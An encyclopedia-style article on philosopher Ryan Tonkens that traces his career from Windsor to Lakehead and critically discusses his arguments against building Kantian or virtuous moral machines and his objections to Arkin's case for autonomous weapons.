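# Ryan Tonkens: philosopher of machine ethics, robot warfare and bioethics

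## Education and research posts, from Windsor to Monash

Ryan Tonkens is a Canadian philosopher who writes on the ethics of robots and on bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. He has been a bioethicist at Lakehead University in Ontario since 2019. Readers of machine ethics know him mainly for *A challenge for machine ethics* (2009), which asks whether the ethical theories that engineers might program into robots would permit anyone to build those robots. The philosophy index PhilArchive lists 39 citations of the paper, the most for any of his work. His next two most cited papers, with 31 and 23 citations, also concern machines. Most of his papers are about medicine or reproduction, but none of these has more than five citations.

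*Dr. Ryan Tonkens*, a Lakehead University staff profile, lists an honours BA in philosophy and psychology and an MA in philosophy, both from the University of Windsor in Ontario, and a PhD in philosophy from York University in Toronto. Most of the dates and posts come from *Ryan Tonkens*, a short University of Windsor notice about its former master's student. Tonkens finished the doctorate in 2012, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Dalhousie University in Halifax, and began a three-year faculty position at Monash University in Australia in 2013.

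### Windsor: computation and Kant

Tonkens grew up in Southern Ontario and published two pieces of his student work from Windsor. One, "Fodor versus Pinker", began as a term paper and came out in the journal *De Philosophia*. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued in *How the Mind Works* that the human mind is a system of computational organs produced by natural selection. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied with the book *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way*.

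In *So How Does the Mind Work?*, Pinker breaks Fodor's case into three claims. The first is that Turing machines, the simple abstract computers of computing theory, cannot match the human ability to infer the best explanation of a set of facts. The second is that a mind of many specialised modules could do so, but is implausible for other reasons. The third is that evolution adds nothing to our understanding of how minds work. Pinker replies to the first claim that Fodor attacked a different thesis, since a mind can be computational without having the architecture of a Turing machine.

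The Windsor notice does not record which side Tonkens took, but the term paper shows that he was reading about minds and computation some years before he wrote about robots. In his later papers on moral machines, he mostly sets that question aside, assuming for the sake of argument that engineers could build them and asking whether they should try.

The other piece came out of his MA thesis on Immanuel Kant's view of suicide. Kant's supreme moral principle is the categorical imperative, a command that binds rational agents whatever they want. One form requires people to act only on a maxim, the principle behind an action, that they could will as a universal law. Another forbids treating people, including oneself, merely as means.

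Kant discussed suicide in several works, and the University of Utah's *Immanuel Kant* collects passages from three of them. According to *Suicide and Homicide*, a paper on Kant's ethics, Kant held that one ought not to kill oneself merely out of self-love when life promises more ill than pleasure. *About the Groundwork*, a set of teaching notes, quotes his reasoning that self-love drives living things to further life, so a nature in which the same feeling destroyed life by law would contradict itself. The maxim therefore cannot be a universal law, and the act breaks what Kant called a perfect duty, one that allows no exception for inclination.

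Tonkens (2006), in *Perfect duties in the face of human imperfection*, objected that this argument applies only to rational agents. According to the thesis abstract, Kant's ethics restricts moral consideration to rational beings, while many people who die by suicide have a severe mental illness and are not rational at the time. The theory therefore leaves out some of the people most at risk, a point Tonkens supported with Canadian statistics. Tonkens ends the thesis by trying to state what an adequate theory of suicide would have to include.

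A Kantian might answer that Kant was describing what a deliberating agent owes himself, not how others should treat someone who cannot deliberate. The philosopher Michael Cholbi had addressed the second question in a 2002 article, arguing that some paternalistic interventions are both effective and consistent with Kantian morality. He also argued that suicide often stems from hopelessness and nihilism, where Kant had assumed self-love.

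Tonkens's "A reply to Cholbi's 'Suicide intervention and non-ideal Kantian theory'" appeared in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in 2007. His main objection, according to the abstract on PhilArchive, was that Cholbi's account did not deal well enough with the psychological complexity of the suicidal person. In 2015 Cholbi and Jukka Varelius published an edited volume that included Tonkens's chapter on robots and assisted dying.

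### York: moral machines and the dissertation

Tonkens published *A challenge for machine ethics* in *Minds and Machines* in 2009, three years before his doctorate, with a York affiliation. Machine ethics tries to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act. In *Out of character* (2012), his second paper on the subject, Tonkens adds that the field has another purpose, because trying to put moral decision-making into robots may help people understand human ethics better.

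An artificial moral agent, or AMA, is a machine that makes moral decisions and acts on them. Tonkens's arguments concern fully autonomous AMAs. His objections do not necessarily apply to a program that advises a doctor or a soldier and leaves the decision to them, and he credits an anonymous reviewer with pressing him on this. He still thought it prudent to raise the problem early, because engineers might develop autonomous agents from these simpler systems.

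The 2009 paper took Kantian ethics as its main case, the same theory Tonkens had addressed in his MA work. In 2006 he was writing about humans whom Kant's theory excludes because they are not rational, and three years later about machines that it might have to include. The later work may have grown out of the earlier, but that is an inference from the subjects and dates, and Tonkens doesn't discuss his motive in his published acknowledgements.

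*Out of character* moved to virtue ethics, the family of theories that judges acts by what a person of good character would do. A Kantian tests the maxim behind an act, whereas a virtue ethicist asks whether the act is just, honest, courageous or callous. Someone can therefore act badly while staying within their rights, a point Tonkens takes from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse. She argued that a woman may have a right to an abortion and yet, in a particular case, exercise it callously or irresponsibly.

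The theory's other main idea is flourishing, which means living well as the kind of being one is. In Aristotelian ethics it is the goal of the virtues, and it involves more than pleasure or getting what one wants. Hursthouse ties flourishing to the nature of living things, an approach that has many critics. In discussing machines, Tonkens keeps only the part of this approach that says how well a thing flourishes depends on its purpose, whether natural or manufactured.

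During the same years, Tonkens was also writing about unborn children. Two of his 2011 papers deal with prenatal genetic enhancement, which means altering the genes of an embryo or fetus to improve its traits rather than to treat a disease. The subject of his dissertation is hard to guess, because neither the Windsor notice nor the Lakehead profile includes its title, subject or supervisor, and by 2012 he had published enough on both machines and enhancement to fill a thesis on either.

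His contacts in machine ethics are easier to trace. At the end of *Out of character*, Tonkens thanks an audience in Fredericton, New Brunswick, and eight people for conversations, including Ronald Arkin, Marcello Guarini, Verena Gottschling, Patrick Lin, John Sullins and Steve Torrance. Arkin is the roboticist whose case for ethical battlefield robots Tonkens attacked in print that same year. *Out of character* cites a 2008 report on military robots with Lin as lead author. Tonkens does not identify anyone he thanks as a supervisor.

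The University of Windsor's *Philosophy*, a list of graduate faculty, shows Guarini there from 2002, including while Tonkens was writing his MA thesis. Guarini also wrote a chapter on robots in war with Paul Bello, which *Out of character* cites. Tonkens could well have met the subject through him at Windsor. The line of thanks in 2012 is evidence that the two had talked by then, but it doesn't show when they first did.

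In the year Tonkens received his doctorate, the International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) gave him its 2012 Brian Michael Goldberg Memorial Award, which recognizes graduate students for outstanding achievements in computing and philosophy. According to IACAP's awards page, *The Covey Award*, Carnegie Mellon University's philosophy department sponsors the $500 award. It commemorates a student whom Carnegie Mellon admitted to its doctoral program in 1991 and who died before he could start.

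The association lists the title of a work for each winner from 2007 to 2010, but for Tonkens it lists only his name and university. The prize was probably for his papers on moral machines, which fit the description better than anything else he had published by then. Sullins, one of the people he thanked, had won the association's early-career prize the year before.

### Dalhousie: Novel Tech Ethics

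The postdoctoral fellowship was at Novel Tech Ethics, a research team in Dalhousie's Faculty of Medicine. Timothy Krahn (2009), a research associate there, writes in *Novel Tech Ethics* that the bioethicist Françoise Baylis set up the team in February 2002 to manage a growing number of young researchers working with her on grants. Most of the members in Halifax were postdoctoral fellows from philosophy, health law, anthropology, disability studies and several other fields. They had offices in an old house on campus and met every week to criticise one another's drafts before submission.

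The team studied technologies that act on the brain, including psychiatric drugs, electrical stimulation and neural implants. It also studied reproductive and genetic technologies, including cloning, embryo manipulation, genetic diagnosis and stem cell research. Krahn counts five research projects on the first group, thirteen on the second, three on justice between generations and eight on health policy. The description does not mention robots.

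A member wrote this account, which is warm about the place and predates Tonkens's fellowship by about three years, but the emphasis seems to have lasted. In October 2013, according to a CV (Krahn 2021), the team and Halifax's libraries held a public film screening on choosing an embryo so that the child can be a donor for a sick sibling. A lecture the team hosted in 2007, "Cyborgs, ratbots and bionic humans", was closer to the topic of machines, but it was about wiring brains to devices.

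The University of Windsor doesn't say what Tonkens worked on during the fellowship or when he held it. The fellowship was probably short, since he finished his PhD in 2012 and started at Monash in 2013.

Tonkens began the work on robots that made his name before his fellowship in a medical faculty, so he did not come to it through medicine. The 2009 paper came years before the fellowship. *Out of character* appeared in 2012, but Tonkens adapted much of one section from the 2009 paper, and the reference list gives 1 February 2010 as the date he retrieved Lin's report. He was evidently gathering material for it, or for something close to it, while still a doctoral student.

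It is less certain where he wrote his two papers on robots in war, from 2012 and 2013, because their publication years alone don't rule out that he finished either of them in Halifax. He had already discussed combat robots in *Out of character*, which cites much of the literature on them.

Tonkens's interest in bioethics also predates the fellowship. His MA thesis was about suicide, and both enhancement papers date from 2011. Monash's research database lists one of them, *Parental wisdom, empirical blindness, and normative evaluation of prenatal genetic enhancement* (2011), as externally published, which fits work from before he joined that university. A team with thirteen projects on genetics and reproduction would have had good reason to want someone who had written those papers. His research therefore seems more likely to have led to the post than to have resulted from it, though no source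 confirms this.

The two lines of work do meet in their method. Tonkens used Hursthouse's point about rights against the builders of virtuous machines, and he later applied it to parents. In *Parental Virtue and Prenatal Genetic Alteration Research*, Tonkens (2015) argues that parents who allow the genetic alteration of an unborn child are less than virtuous even where they have a right to do it. So his machine ethics did draw on some bioethics, through his reading about abortion and good character.

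### Monash and the years to 2019

At Monash, Tonkens worked in the Centre for Human Bioethics in Clayton, Victoria. *'My child will never initiate Ultimate Harm'* (Tonkens, 2014) lists the centre as his address. The paper argues against moral enhancement, the use of biomedical means to make people morally better. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* received the manuscript on 30 September 2013, in his first year at Monash.

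In Australia his writing shifted towards medicine. PhilArchive lists eleven works from 2014 to 2018, if a book review that appears twice is counted once. Only two deal with machines, both from 2015: the chapter on assisted dying and an article with Marc Champagne on responsibility for what military robots do. The rest are about embryos, organ transplants, parents and patients.

Tonkens's three-year post began in 2013 and should have ended in 2016, and he joined Lakehead University in January 2019. Lakehead's welcome notice, *Introducing Bioethicist*, says he came from Monash. Lakehead's announcement of a talk he gave that March, *Refining the role of flourishing in virtue-based accounts* (2019), also says he taught at Monash before the move, though it wrongly places Monash in Adelaide, which is in a different state.

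The simplest explanation is that Monash extended the appointment or gave him another one. Consistent with this, he published papers in the *Monash Bioethics Review* in 2016 and 2018. In the second, he argued against a law in Victoria that required criminal record checks of fertility patients. But people keep publishing about a place after they leave it, and none of these sources gives his title at Monash after 2016 or the date he left.

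## Whether moral theories permit building moral machines, 2009 to 2012

In *A challenge for machine ethics*, Tonkens asked whether Kant's moral theory permits anyone to build a machine that follows it. At the time, researchers were asking which moral theories a computer could follow, and Kant's looked like a good candidate. Powers (2006) had argued in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* that a theory made of rules suits a computer, and had sketched three ways for a machine to reason with such rules. In the simplest, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts.

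The question comes from his consistency constraint, which requires that the ethical theory engineers put into a machine permit them to make that machine. For example, if a theory forbids creating any being to serve others, an engineer who accepts it can't consistently build a household robot and give it that theory to live by. White's *Autonomous Reboot*, a long reply that quotes the 2009 paper page by page, reports that Tonkens called this kind of inconsistency hypocritical. Tonkens also thought that the moral standing of making a machine carries over to the machine, so engineers who broke the machine's own ethics in building it would not have built a genuine ethical robot, and machine ethics would have failed at its main task.

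The charge of hypocrisy works best against builders who hold the theory themselves. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, might give a robot Kantian rules because they make it predictable. That seems no more hypocritical than teaching a small child a simpler rule than the one adults use. It is also doubtful that building a machine wrongly makes the machine itself unethical, since a child conceived through deception can grow up honest. So the constraint seems to apply only to engineers who want to live by the ethics they install. This result is too narrow to show that the whole field would fail, if that was Tonkens's aim.

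### The robot that cannot hold its fire

On Tonkens's reading of Kant, an action is moral only if it conforms to the categorical imperative and a rational, free agent does it out of duty. A machine that merely produces the right behaviour therefore does not act morally.

Tonkens then says that machine ethicists want "an ethical robot, not one who sometimes acts ethically". The rules in such a robot's program would determine everything it did, so it would have no free will. His example is a military robot that cannot hold its fire when it has sound orders to shoot. A human soldier with the same orders could choose not to shoot, rightly or wrongly. The robot's obedience is closer to a compulsion, so on Kant's account the robot isn't a moral agent, even if a moral agent would have fired the same shots.

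This step treats never doing wrong as the same thing as being unable to do wrong. Tonkens himself separates the two in a note to *Out of character*, where he writes that virtuous agents are able to act viciously but don't. White makes a related point that free people often follow orders, as members of a team or a family, and stay free because they could refuse. So a robot that always fired on sound orders might still be free if it would have refused unsound ones for its own reasons. The example supports Tonkens only because he stipulates that the robot cannot do this.

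A better argument for his conclusion concerns where the robot's rules come from. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, start from Kant's idea of autonomy, in which people answer only to laws they give themselves. They argue that a robot gets its laws from what Kant called "an alien hand", whether programmers wrote them or the robot learned them from experience. Tonkens had written about programmed rules, but engineers now train most AI systems on data, so his argument would be out of date without the point about learned rules.

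Benossi and Bernecker add two requirements that they think no robot meets. First, an autonomous being must make the moral law binding on itself, not just follow it. Second, a being that can be tempted to break that law, as humans can, needs feelings through which the law affects it, such as conscience and self-respect. They conclude that nobody knows how to build a robot that would meet Kant's requirements.

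Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reach the same verdict using Kant's example of a merchant who charges every customer the same fair price because it is good for business. The merchant's conduct agrees with duty but doesn't come from it, and Manna and Nath think the same of anything a machine does. In their view, a machine follows only hypothetical imperatives, commands that tell an agent what to do to achieve some further goal, in this case the user's happiness. If a programmer tried to encode the categorical imperative, it too would become an instruction for reaching a goal someone else chose. They suggest that engineers can instead build a performer whose actions people judge by their usefulness.

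Neither of these works cites Tonkens, but both support the first half of his case, that a machine that does what its program dictates is not a Kantian agent. Manna and Nath argue less convincingly that machines lack freedom because they are deterministic. By their own account, Kant believed that human freedom exists alongside ordinary natural causes. If a creature with a brain can be free in this way, Manna and Nath need to explain why a computer cannot. Their reason is that machines lack consciousness, but philosophers still disagree about whether a machine could have it.

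### If the machine were free

Tonkens argues that if engineers did build a rational and free machine, they would violate the categorical imperative. Their reasons for building it all concern human ends, so they would be treating it merely as a means. They would also be adopting a principle on the machine's behalf while exempting themselves from it, the kind of contradiction Kant's universal law test is supposed to catch.

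To treat the machine as an end in itself, people would have to respect it as an equal member of the moral community. Tonkens thought this meant giving it rights, opportunities and status much like those of humans. He assumed that machine ethicists did not want to go that far. He wrote that the default should be to refuse machines human rights, and that anyone who wanted to grant them had to supply the reasons.

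His last charge is that a Kantian machine would apply the moral law to itself, find that its existence was inconsistent with morality, and come to see itself as abhorrent. White imagines the machine waking each morning disgusted with itself, and able to end that disgust only by destroying itself.

White agrees that a Kantian agent must be free enough to act immorally sometimes, and that machine ethicists have mostly not wanted to build such an agent. But he denies that building one violates any imperative. His main addition is conscience, which Kant treated as the inner judge of one's actions. White argues that engineers do nothing wrong if they create the machine in good conscience and then let it live as an end in itself, and that the machine would then have no cause for disgust.

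The argument depends mostly on letting the machine live as an end in itself. The engineer's sincerity proves little, because a sincere engineer can still be mistaken about what is permissible. But an engineer who really gave the machine its freedom would no longer be treating it *merely* as a means, which is all that Kant forbids. People who hire a plumber use the plumber as a means, but they do no wrong as long as the plumber is free to turn down the job. Tonkens came close to granting this point in 2012. In another note to *Out of character*, he says that a machine has no autonomy to violate until someone has given it autonomy. If so, the wrong lies in how people use the machine after they have made it.

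The self-disgust argument has a simpler answer than an appeal to conscience. Even if a machine learned that its creators acted wrongly in making it, it would not follow that its existence is wrong. Kant's argument against suicide would also apply to a rational machine, which would have to respect the rational nature in itself as much as in anyone else.

White goes further and suggests that Kant's ethics may *require* people to build moral machines. He takes the argument from a 1974 article by Laslo Versenyi. A moral agent is an end in itself whatever its body is made of, and the moral law requires us to pursue moral ends, not specifically human ones. If people can create more moral agents, neglecting that ability would waste a natural gift, which nobody can will as a universal law.

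This proves less than White wants, because Kant considered the duty to develop one's talents imperfect, meaning that people may choose how and how far to fulfil it. Someone with a gift for robotics could satisfy it by building better prosthetic limbs. Versenyi also conceded that a perfectly safe moral robot was unattainable, because it would need nearly unlimited knowledge of what helps and harms people. His alternative was a robot identical to human beings in structure and programming. It would be as safe as a person, and so not the reliable machine that Tonkens says researchers in the field want.

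Benossi and Bernecker ask the opposite question, whether people may deliberately keep robots from becoming moral agents. They test this policy with the universal law formula and conclude that people may. Nobody could will a world in which people stopped one another from developing morally, since that would destroy humanity's ability to act morally. But we can both imagine and will a world in which people keep robots from becoming moral agents.

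They also consider more generous readings of Kant, on which animals deserve moral concern because they have preferences of their own. They argue that robots don't qualify even on these readings, because anything that looks like a robot's desire is the result of our programming. If they are right, engineers can build obedient machines without wronging the machines, as long as the machines' use respects human beings. That would satisfy most manufacturers, but it doesn't help the machine ethicists Tonkens was addressing, who want a real moral agent.

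### Virtuous machines and virtuous engineers

Tonkens told machine ethicists to look elsewhere for a theory, but he didn't think that changing theories would remove the question. According to Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines*, he suggested in 2009 that utilitarianism might not permit moral machines either, because the billions of dollars needed to develop them could do more good in health care or public education. Formosa and Ryan reply that societies can pay for both, and that nobody expects a field of research to prove that it is the best possible use of money. That is how people usually judge research, but a strict utilitarian does expect such proof, so Tonkens's question is fair, though answering it takes economics.

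By 2012, virtue ethics was another candidate for machine morality. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had proposed it as a promising source in *Moral Machines* (2009), without claiming it was the best or the only one. They also had reservations about some uses of robots. They set aside the disputes among virtue ethicists to ask whether a computer could handle the theory. *Out of character* examines whether virtue ethics allows anyone to create a virtuous machine, a question they had left open.

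Tonkens's objections are about whether building moral machines is permissible, rather than whether it is feasible. Critics often complain that virtue ethics is too vague to tell people what to do, but he thinks this might matter less for a machine, because programmers can give it much more explicit guidance. He also thinks machines may even be better than humans at modelling a perfectly virtuous person.

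The first concerns the machine's own flourishing. Tonkens argues that the traditional definition of a machine, as a tool whose purpose is whatever its user wants done, stops fitting once a machine has the qualities of a moral agent. It is then an independent moral being, and its makers have to consider whether the life they have planned for it is good for a thing of its kind. Any moral agent is also a moral patient, meaning a being that others have duties towards. He says it would be inconsistent to deny such a machine respect because it isn't human.

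In 2009, Tonkens thought that the default was to refuse rights to machines and that anyone who disagreed had the burden of proof. By 2012, he held that consistency requires giving autonomous machines some rights, though these need not match human rights in every respect. He still said that we should hesitate to develop machines to that point. His later position is easier to defend because he no longer has to treat human rights as the only alternative to no rights.

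His second objection is about consent. It is usually wrong to make an autonomous person act against their will, and Tonkens thinks the same may hold for an autonomous machine that receives its duties from a designer. If a later model of sex robot could refuse a proposed act, for example, forcing it would raise the question of whether this was rape. If its makers left out the power to refuse while making it autonomous in other ways, he writes, the result would be "forced concubinage". Engineers could avoid these problems by not making machines autonomous, but they would then give up the goal of the field as he understands it.

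The third objection is about the engineer, though Tonkens admits that he can't discuss it in detail. A good engineer may need professional virtues that differ from those of a good person in general. But engineers are people too, so no human vice can count as a professional virtue. Even if promoting justice is not part of an engineer's job, an engineer may not work against it. Tonkens adds Hursthouse's point that someone can exercise a right callously, so a company can't justify building the machine just by showing that it has a right to do so. This objection could hold even if machines had no rights, because it rests on the character of the people who make them.

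Tonkens exempts ethical advisers and other near-term systems from his argument, and he says in a note that nothing so far suggests that the consistency constraint is impossible to meet. *Out of character* therefore rules out one theory for one kind of machine, and another theory might still meet the constraint.

Hardly anyone had tried to implement the central ideas of virtue ethics in a machine when Stenseke (2021) set out to do so in *Artificial virtuous agents*. The paper offers the kind of demonstration that Wallach and Allen's proposal lacked, and it advances the part of the problem that Tonkens had conceded. A working virtuous machine would not settle his question of whether moral theories permit building one, but would make it more urgent.

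### Which machines have rights?

Formosa and Ryan give the most direct reply to both papers. They treat the Kantian objection and the virtue objection as versions of one worry, that moral machines would be slaves. Their answer depends on the kind of machine, which they classify using the philosopher James Moor's four-level scale. The lowest level covers anything whose effects matter morally, such as a kettle that can burn someone. The second covers machines with safe behaviour built in, such as a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent, the third level, represents moral considerations and acts on them. A full ethical agent, the highest level, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

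They further divide explicit agents into those that handle one kind of problem and those that can handle almost any. Their example of the first kind is a self-driving car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. The car acts on a crude moral principle, and using it as a car does not wrong it. A general-purpose moral machine without consciousness may have no rights either, but they think people should still treat it decently if it looks or talks like a human, because cruelty to it could encourage cruelty to people. Only full ethical agents would clearly have a right not to be slaves.

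On this view, the objection does not apply to most of the machines that anyone wants to build. Tonkens might disagree, because he aimed his argument at explicit as well as full ethical agents, provided that they were autonomous. The disagreement depends on what "autonomous" means. For Formosa and Ryan, a machine is autonomous if it makes its judgments without a human directing it at the time, as the car does. Kant's autonomy is far more demanding, and a machine can easily be autonomous in Formosa and Ryan's sense without having it. Tonkens needs Kant's sense for his claims about rights, so Formosa and Ryan are right about the car.

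They are less convincing when they reduce all of Tonkens's objections to slavery, because that leaves out the charge of hypocrisy in his 2009 paper and the concern about the engineer's character in his 2012 one. Their general strategy could cover both, though. They suggest asking which moral machines are permissible, in which settings and for what purposes, rather than whether moral machines are permissible in general. For example, they are ready to consider an outright ban on robots that kill people in war, but they defend self-driving cars that make moral choices in an emergency.

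### Would the argument forbid having children?

Parents also create moral agents, often for reasons of their own, such as wanting company, an heir or help on the farm. No child consents to being born, and parents choose much of what a child first learns to value. If it is wrong to create a rational being for one's own purposes and without its consent, then many parents have done wrong, which is hard to believe.

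Formosa and Ryan use the comparison against Tonkens. They argue that because we may not enslave children, we have reason to treat them well, which nobody takes as a reason not to have any, and that the same should go for conscious machines. They add that it might be better for such a machine to exist in a world that enslaves robots than never to exist, though people would have reason to end the slavery.

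That last suggestion goes too far. A couple who conceived a child in order to sell it into service would be doing something terrible, even if the child later found life worth living. Ordinary parents are different because they expect to hand over control. A child who was supposed to take on the farm can leave for the city, and decent parents will accept it. Tonkens could say that engineers don't intend to hand over control, because they build a machine for a task and mean to keep it at that task.

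Benossi and Bernecker argue that children have the potential for practical reason, so adults have a duty not to obstruct their moral growth. In their view, robots have no such potential, so nobody owes them an upbringing. This is a good reason not to treat today's robots as children, but it doesn't settle the case Tonkens raised, in which the machine is already rational and free.

White is happier with the comparison to parents. He takes it from a later paper by Powers, who likened machine ethicists to new parents muddling through. White objects that good parents try to do better than that, and that engineers should answer for their machines' mistakes much as parents can for a child's. He adds that people build many robots to be unfeeling killers but don't usually raise children that way.

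The comparison narrows Tonkens's argument. It still counts against making a free being, whether a machine or a child, and holding it to a purpose it had no part in choosing, but not against making one and then setting it free. Tonkens recognized this possibility in 2012 and called it an open question whether giving a robot a say in its own purpose would solve the problem. He presumed that developers did not intend to do so.

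## Robots in war, 2012 and 2013

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. "Autonomous" has its weaker, engineering sense here, which means only that people have handed a decision to a machine they programmed, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin explains in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office. Such a weapon has no freedom to violate, so it is hard to argue that using it is slavery. In 2012, Tonkens objected instead to what these weapons would do to war.

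Under a loose definition, militaries have had autonomous weapons for a long time. A landmine explodes without an operator's command, and the Phalanx guns on warships can find, track and shoot at a target by themselves. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, therefore adds the condition that the weapon must be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly.

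Both sides of the debate draw on just war theory, the main tradition in the ethics of war, which covers when a state may go to war and how it may fight. When fighting, soldiers must distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid harm to civilians that is out of proportion to the military gain, and use no more force than they need. Arkin's case for robots is almost entirely about how armies fight, and Tonkens's best objection is that this leaves too much out.

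### Arkin's case for robot soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin assumes that wars will continue and that armies will eventually use autonomous robots in them. He claims that these robots could follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that this would save civilian lives, but he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, which included needlessly damaging property and hitting or kicking people. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that troops owed noncombatants dignity and respect. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, 60% of the marines and 45% of the soldiers did not say that they would.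 Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated noncombatants.

Arkin thinks a robot could avoid many of the causes of this behaviour. It does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target before shooting. It also feels no fear or anger and has no desire for revenge when others are killed. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin says robots need not share this weakness. He expects them to have better sensors and to combine information faster. They could also watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes, which might deter some crimes.

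Arkin's laboratory designed an "ethical governor" to make a robot obey the laws of war, naming it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the software proposes firing, the governor checks whether the robot's certainty in identifying the target meets a threshold that people set before the mission. It then checks a list of prohibitions, such as a rule against attacking near a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the robot does not fire.

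Even if an attack passes these checks, the governor blocks it unless there is also a positive obligation to attack, which comes from a human commander's orders for the mission. Finally, the governor compares weapons and firing positions to find the combination that would neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. If even the best option would do too much damage for the value of the target, the robot doesn't fire. Unlike the robot in Tonkens's 2009 example, this one can withhold fire, but only when its rules require it.

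Most of the difficulty is in the first check. If the robot's sensors misclassify a farmer as a fighter with high confidence, the governor will apply the rules for fighters to him. Arkin listed target identification among the "daunting problems" that remained, and he had tested the prototype only in simulation. His figures show that soldiers often behave badly, but he had no comparable figures for robots.

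### The case against robotic warfare

Tonkens replied in the same journal, the *Journal of Military Ethics*, with *The Case Against Robotic Warfare* (2012). According to the abstract, he sympathises with Arkin's motives and agrees that if people build these machines, they ought to program them to behave ethically, but he does not think this is a good reason to build them.

He first says it is not yet clear that robots would behave better than soldiers. Sparrow gives several examples of why behaving well is hard for a robot. A robot hunting armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Even if it can, not everyone carrying a rifle is a combatant, since men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour. A badly wounded soldier, whom the laws of war protect, can look much like a soldier lying in ambush. People often resolve such cases by asking what someone in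 that position would probably do, and Sparrow doubts that a computer could do the same without general intelligence close to a human's.

Progress in AI is more likely to weaken this objection than his others. Machines have become much better at recognising objects and reasoning about context since 2012, and Tonkens limited his claim to what was clear at the time. His other objections would apply even if the robots behaved as well as Arkin hoped.

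One objection is that human soldiers will go on committing crimes for as long as they fight in the war. Tonkens adds that automated warfare will bring complicated ethical challenges of its own, which may make the soldiers' behaviour worse. Another objection is that a better-behaved combatant doesn't guarantee a more ethical war.

Suppose that an army fights 1,000 engagements a year, and that its soldiers attack civilians unlawfully in 5% of them, while robots would do so in only 2%. The army gives the robots 400 of the engagements.

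| Invented scenario | Unlawful attacks by robots | Unlawful attacks by soldiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers fight all 1,000 engagements | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Robots fight 400 and soldiers fight 600 | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| The same, but the soldiers' rate rises to 7% | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| The army fights 1,500 engagements, 40% of them with robots | 12 | 45 | 57 |

The robots are 60% better than the soldiers, but the total falls by only 24% because soldiers still do most of the fighting. If working alongside robots confuses the soldiers or leaves them with the harder jobs, their rate could rise, and a rise from 5% to 7% would cancel the gain.

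The last row covers the war as a whole. Suppose the robots make fighting cheaper and politically safer, so the government fights 50% more. Everyone in the army behaves as well as in the second row, but there are more unlawful attacks than there were without robots. There are also more lawful killings, which the table leaves out. Sparrow considers this a real danger, because governments may be more willing to use force when none of their own troops will be killed. But he points out that remotely piloted drones and other long-range weapons create the same danger, so it isn't an objection to autonomy in particular.

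Tonkens goes a little too far when he writes that better-behaved machines would show "nothing" about whether the war is more ethical. If nothing else changed, they would make it better, as the second row of the table shows. But he does establish that Arkin also needs evidence about the other effects, including how soldiers would behave and how often governments would fight. The numbers in the table could easily favour Arkin. For example, if the army fought 20% more engagements at the original rates, the total would still be lower than before.

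Tonkens's last objection is that robots may not be the best way to prevent soldiers' crimes. Arkin's own survey supports this. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the marines did not agree that their officers had made clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants. Around three in ten had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know what to do, despite their training. An army could address both problems without using robots. It could also give angry or exhausted units more rest, since the survey linked misconduct to anger and heavy combat.

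Arkin answers that even trained people can't reliably follow the laws of war in the horror of battle. He may be right, but some of his reasons for using robots don't require arming them. A robot that records what soldiers do could deter crimes without carrying a gun. A soldier who operates a robot remotely has no more need to shoot first than an autonomous robot does. Remote operators still make terrible mistakes, as Arkin notes, but deciding which remedy works best requires comparing armed autonomous robots with these alternatives.

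### Arkin's later position

Arkin later kept his main claim but added more conditions. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he wanted a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. He expected robots to do better than soldiers only under "bounded morality", narrow situations in which a machine needs just a small part of human moral ability. If they did, he thought there might be a moral duty to use them.

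Two years later, Arkin (2015) gave examples of such missions, including clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. He preferred to limit the robots to intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a fight against insurgents. He thought they should work alongside soldiers, not replace them. By 2017, he estimated that ethical software for the battlefield was probably still a decade or two away. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) again said that armies should not release the weapons until the weapons had shown humanitarian benefits. He wrote that states should ban them if they could not reduce civilian harm.

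Arkin doesn't mention Tonkens in these pieces, but he answers some of Tonkens's objections. If armies test the robots before using them, nobody has to take their good behaviour on trust. Arkin also welcomes other remedies, and suggests software that would advise soldiers on ethical decisions. Tonkens had exempted advisory systems from his objections to moral machines, so the two men are close on this point.

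Tonkens and Arkin still disagree widely about the war as a whole. Keeping soldiers beside the robots is sensible for other reasons, but the soldiers can still commit crimes unless the robots' presence restrains them. Arkin's test compares a robot with a soldier on the same kind of mission, so a robot could pass it in a war that would never have started without robots. In 2013 he listed this worry among the counterarguments and said he had answered it elsewhere. He added that peace is always preferable to war, and that his argument applies only once people have failed to keep the peace.

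### Should robots be pacifists?

Tonkens returned to the subject in *Should autonomous robots be pacifists?* (2013), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Most of the debate had been about whether autonomous weapons are consistent with the laws of war and just war theory, and whether they would make war more ethical. Tonkens finds both questions inadequate. He asks instead whether autonomous robots should be pacifists, which shifts attention from how well a weapon performs to the values its makers give it.

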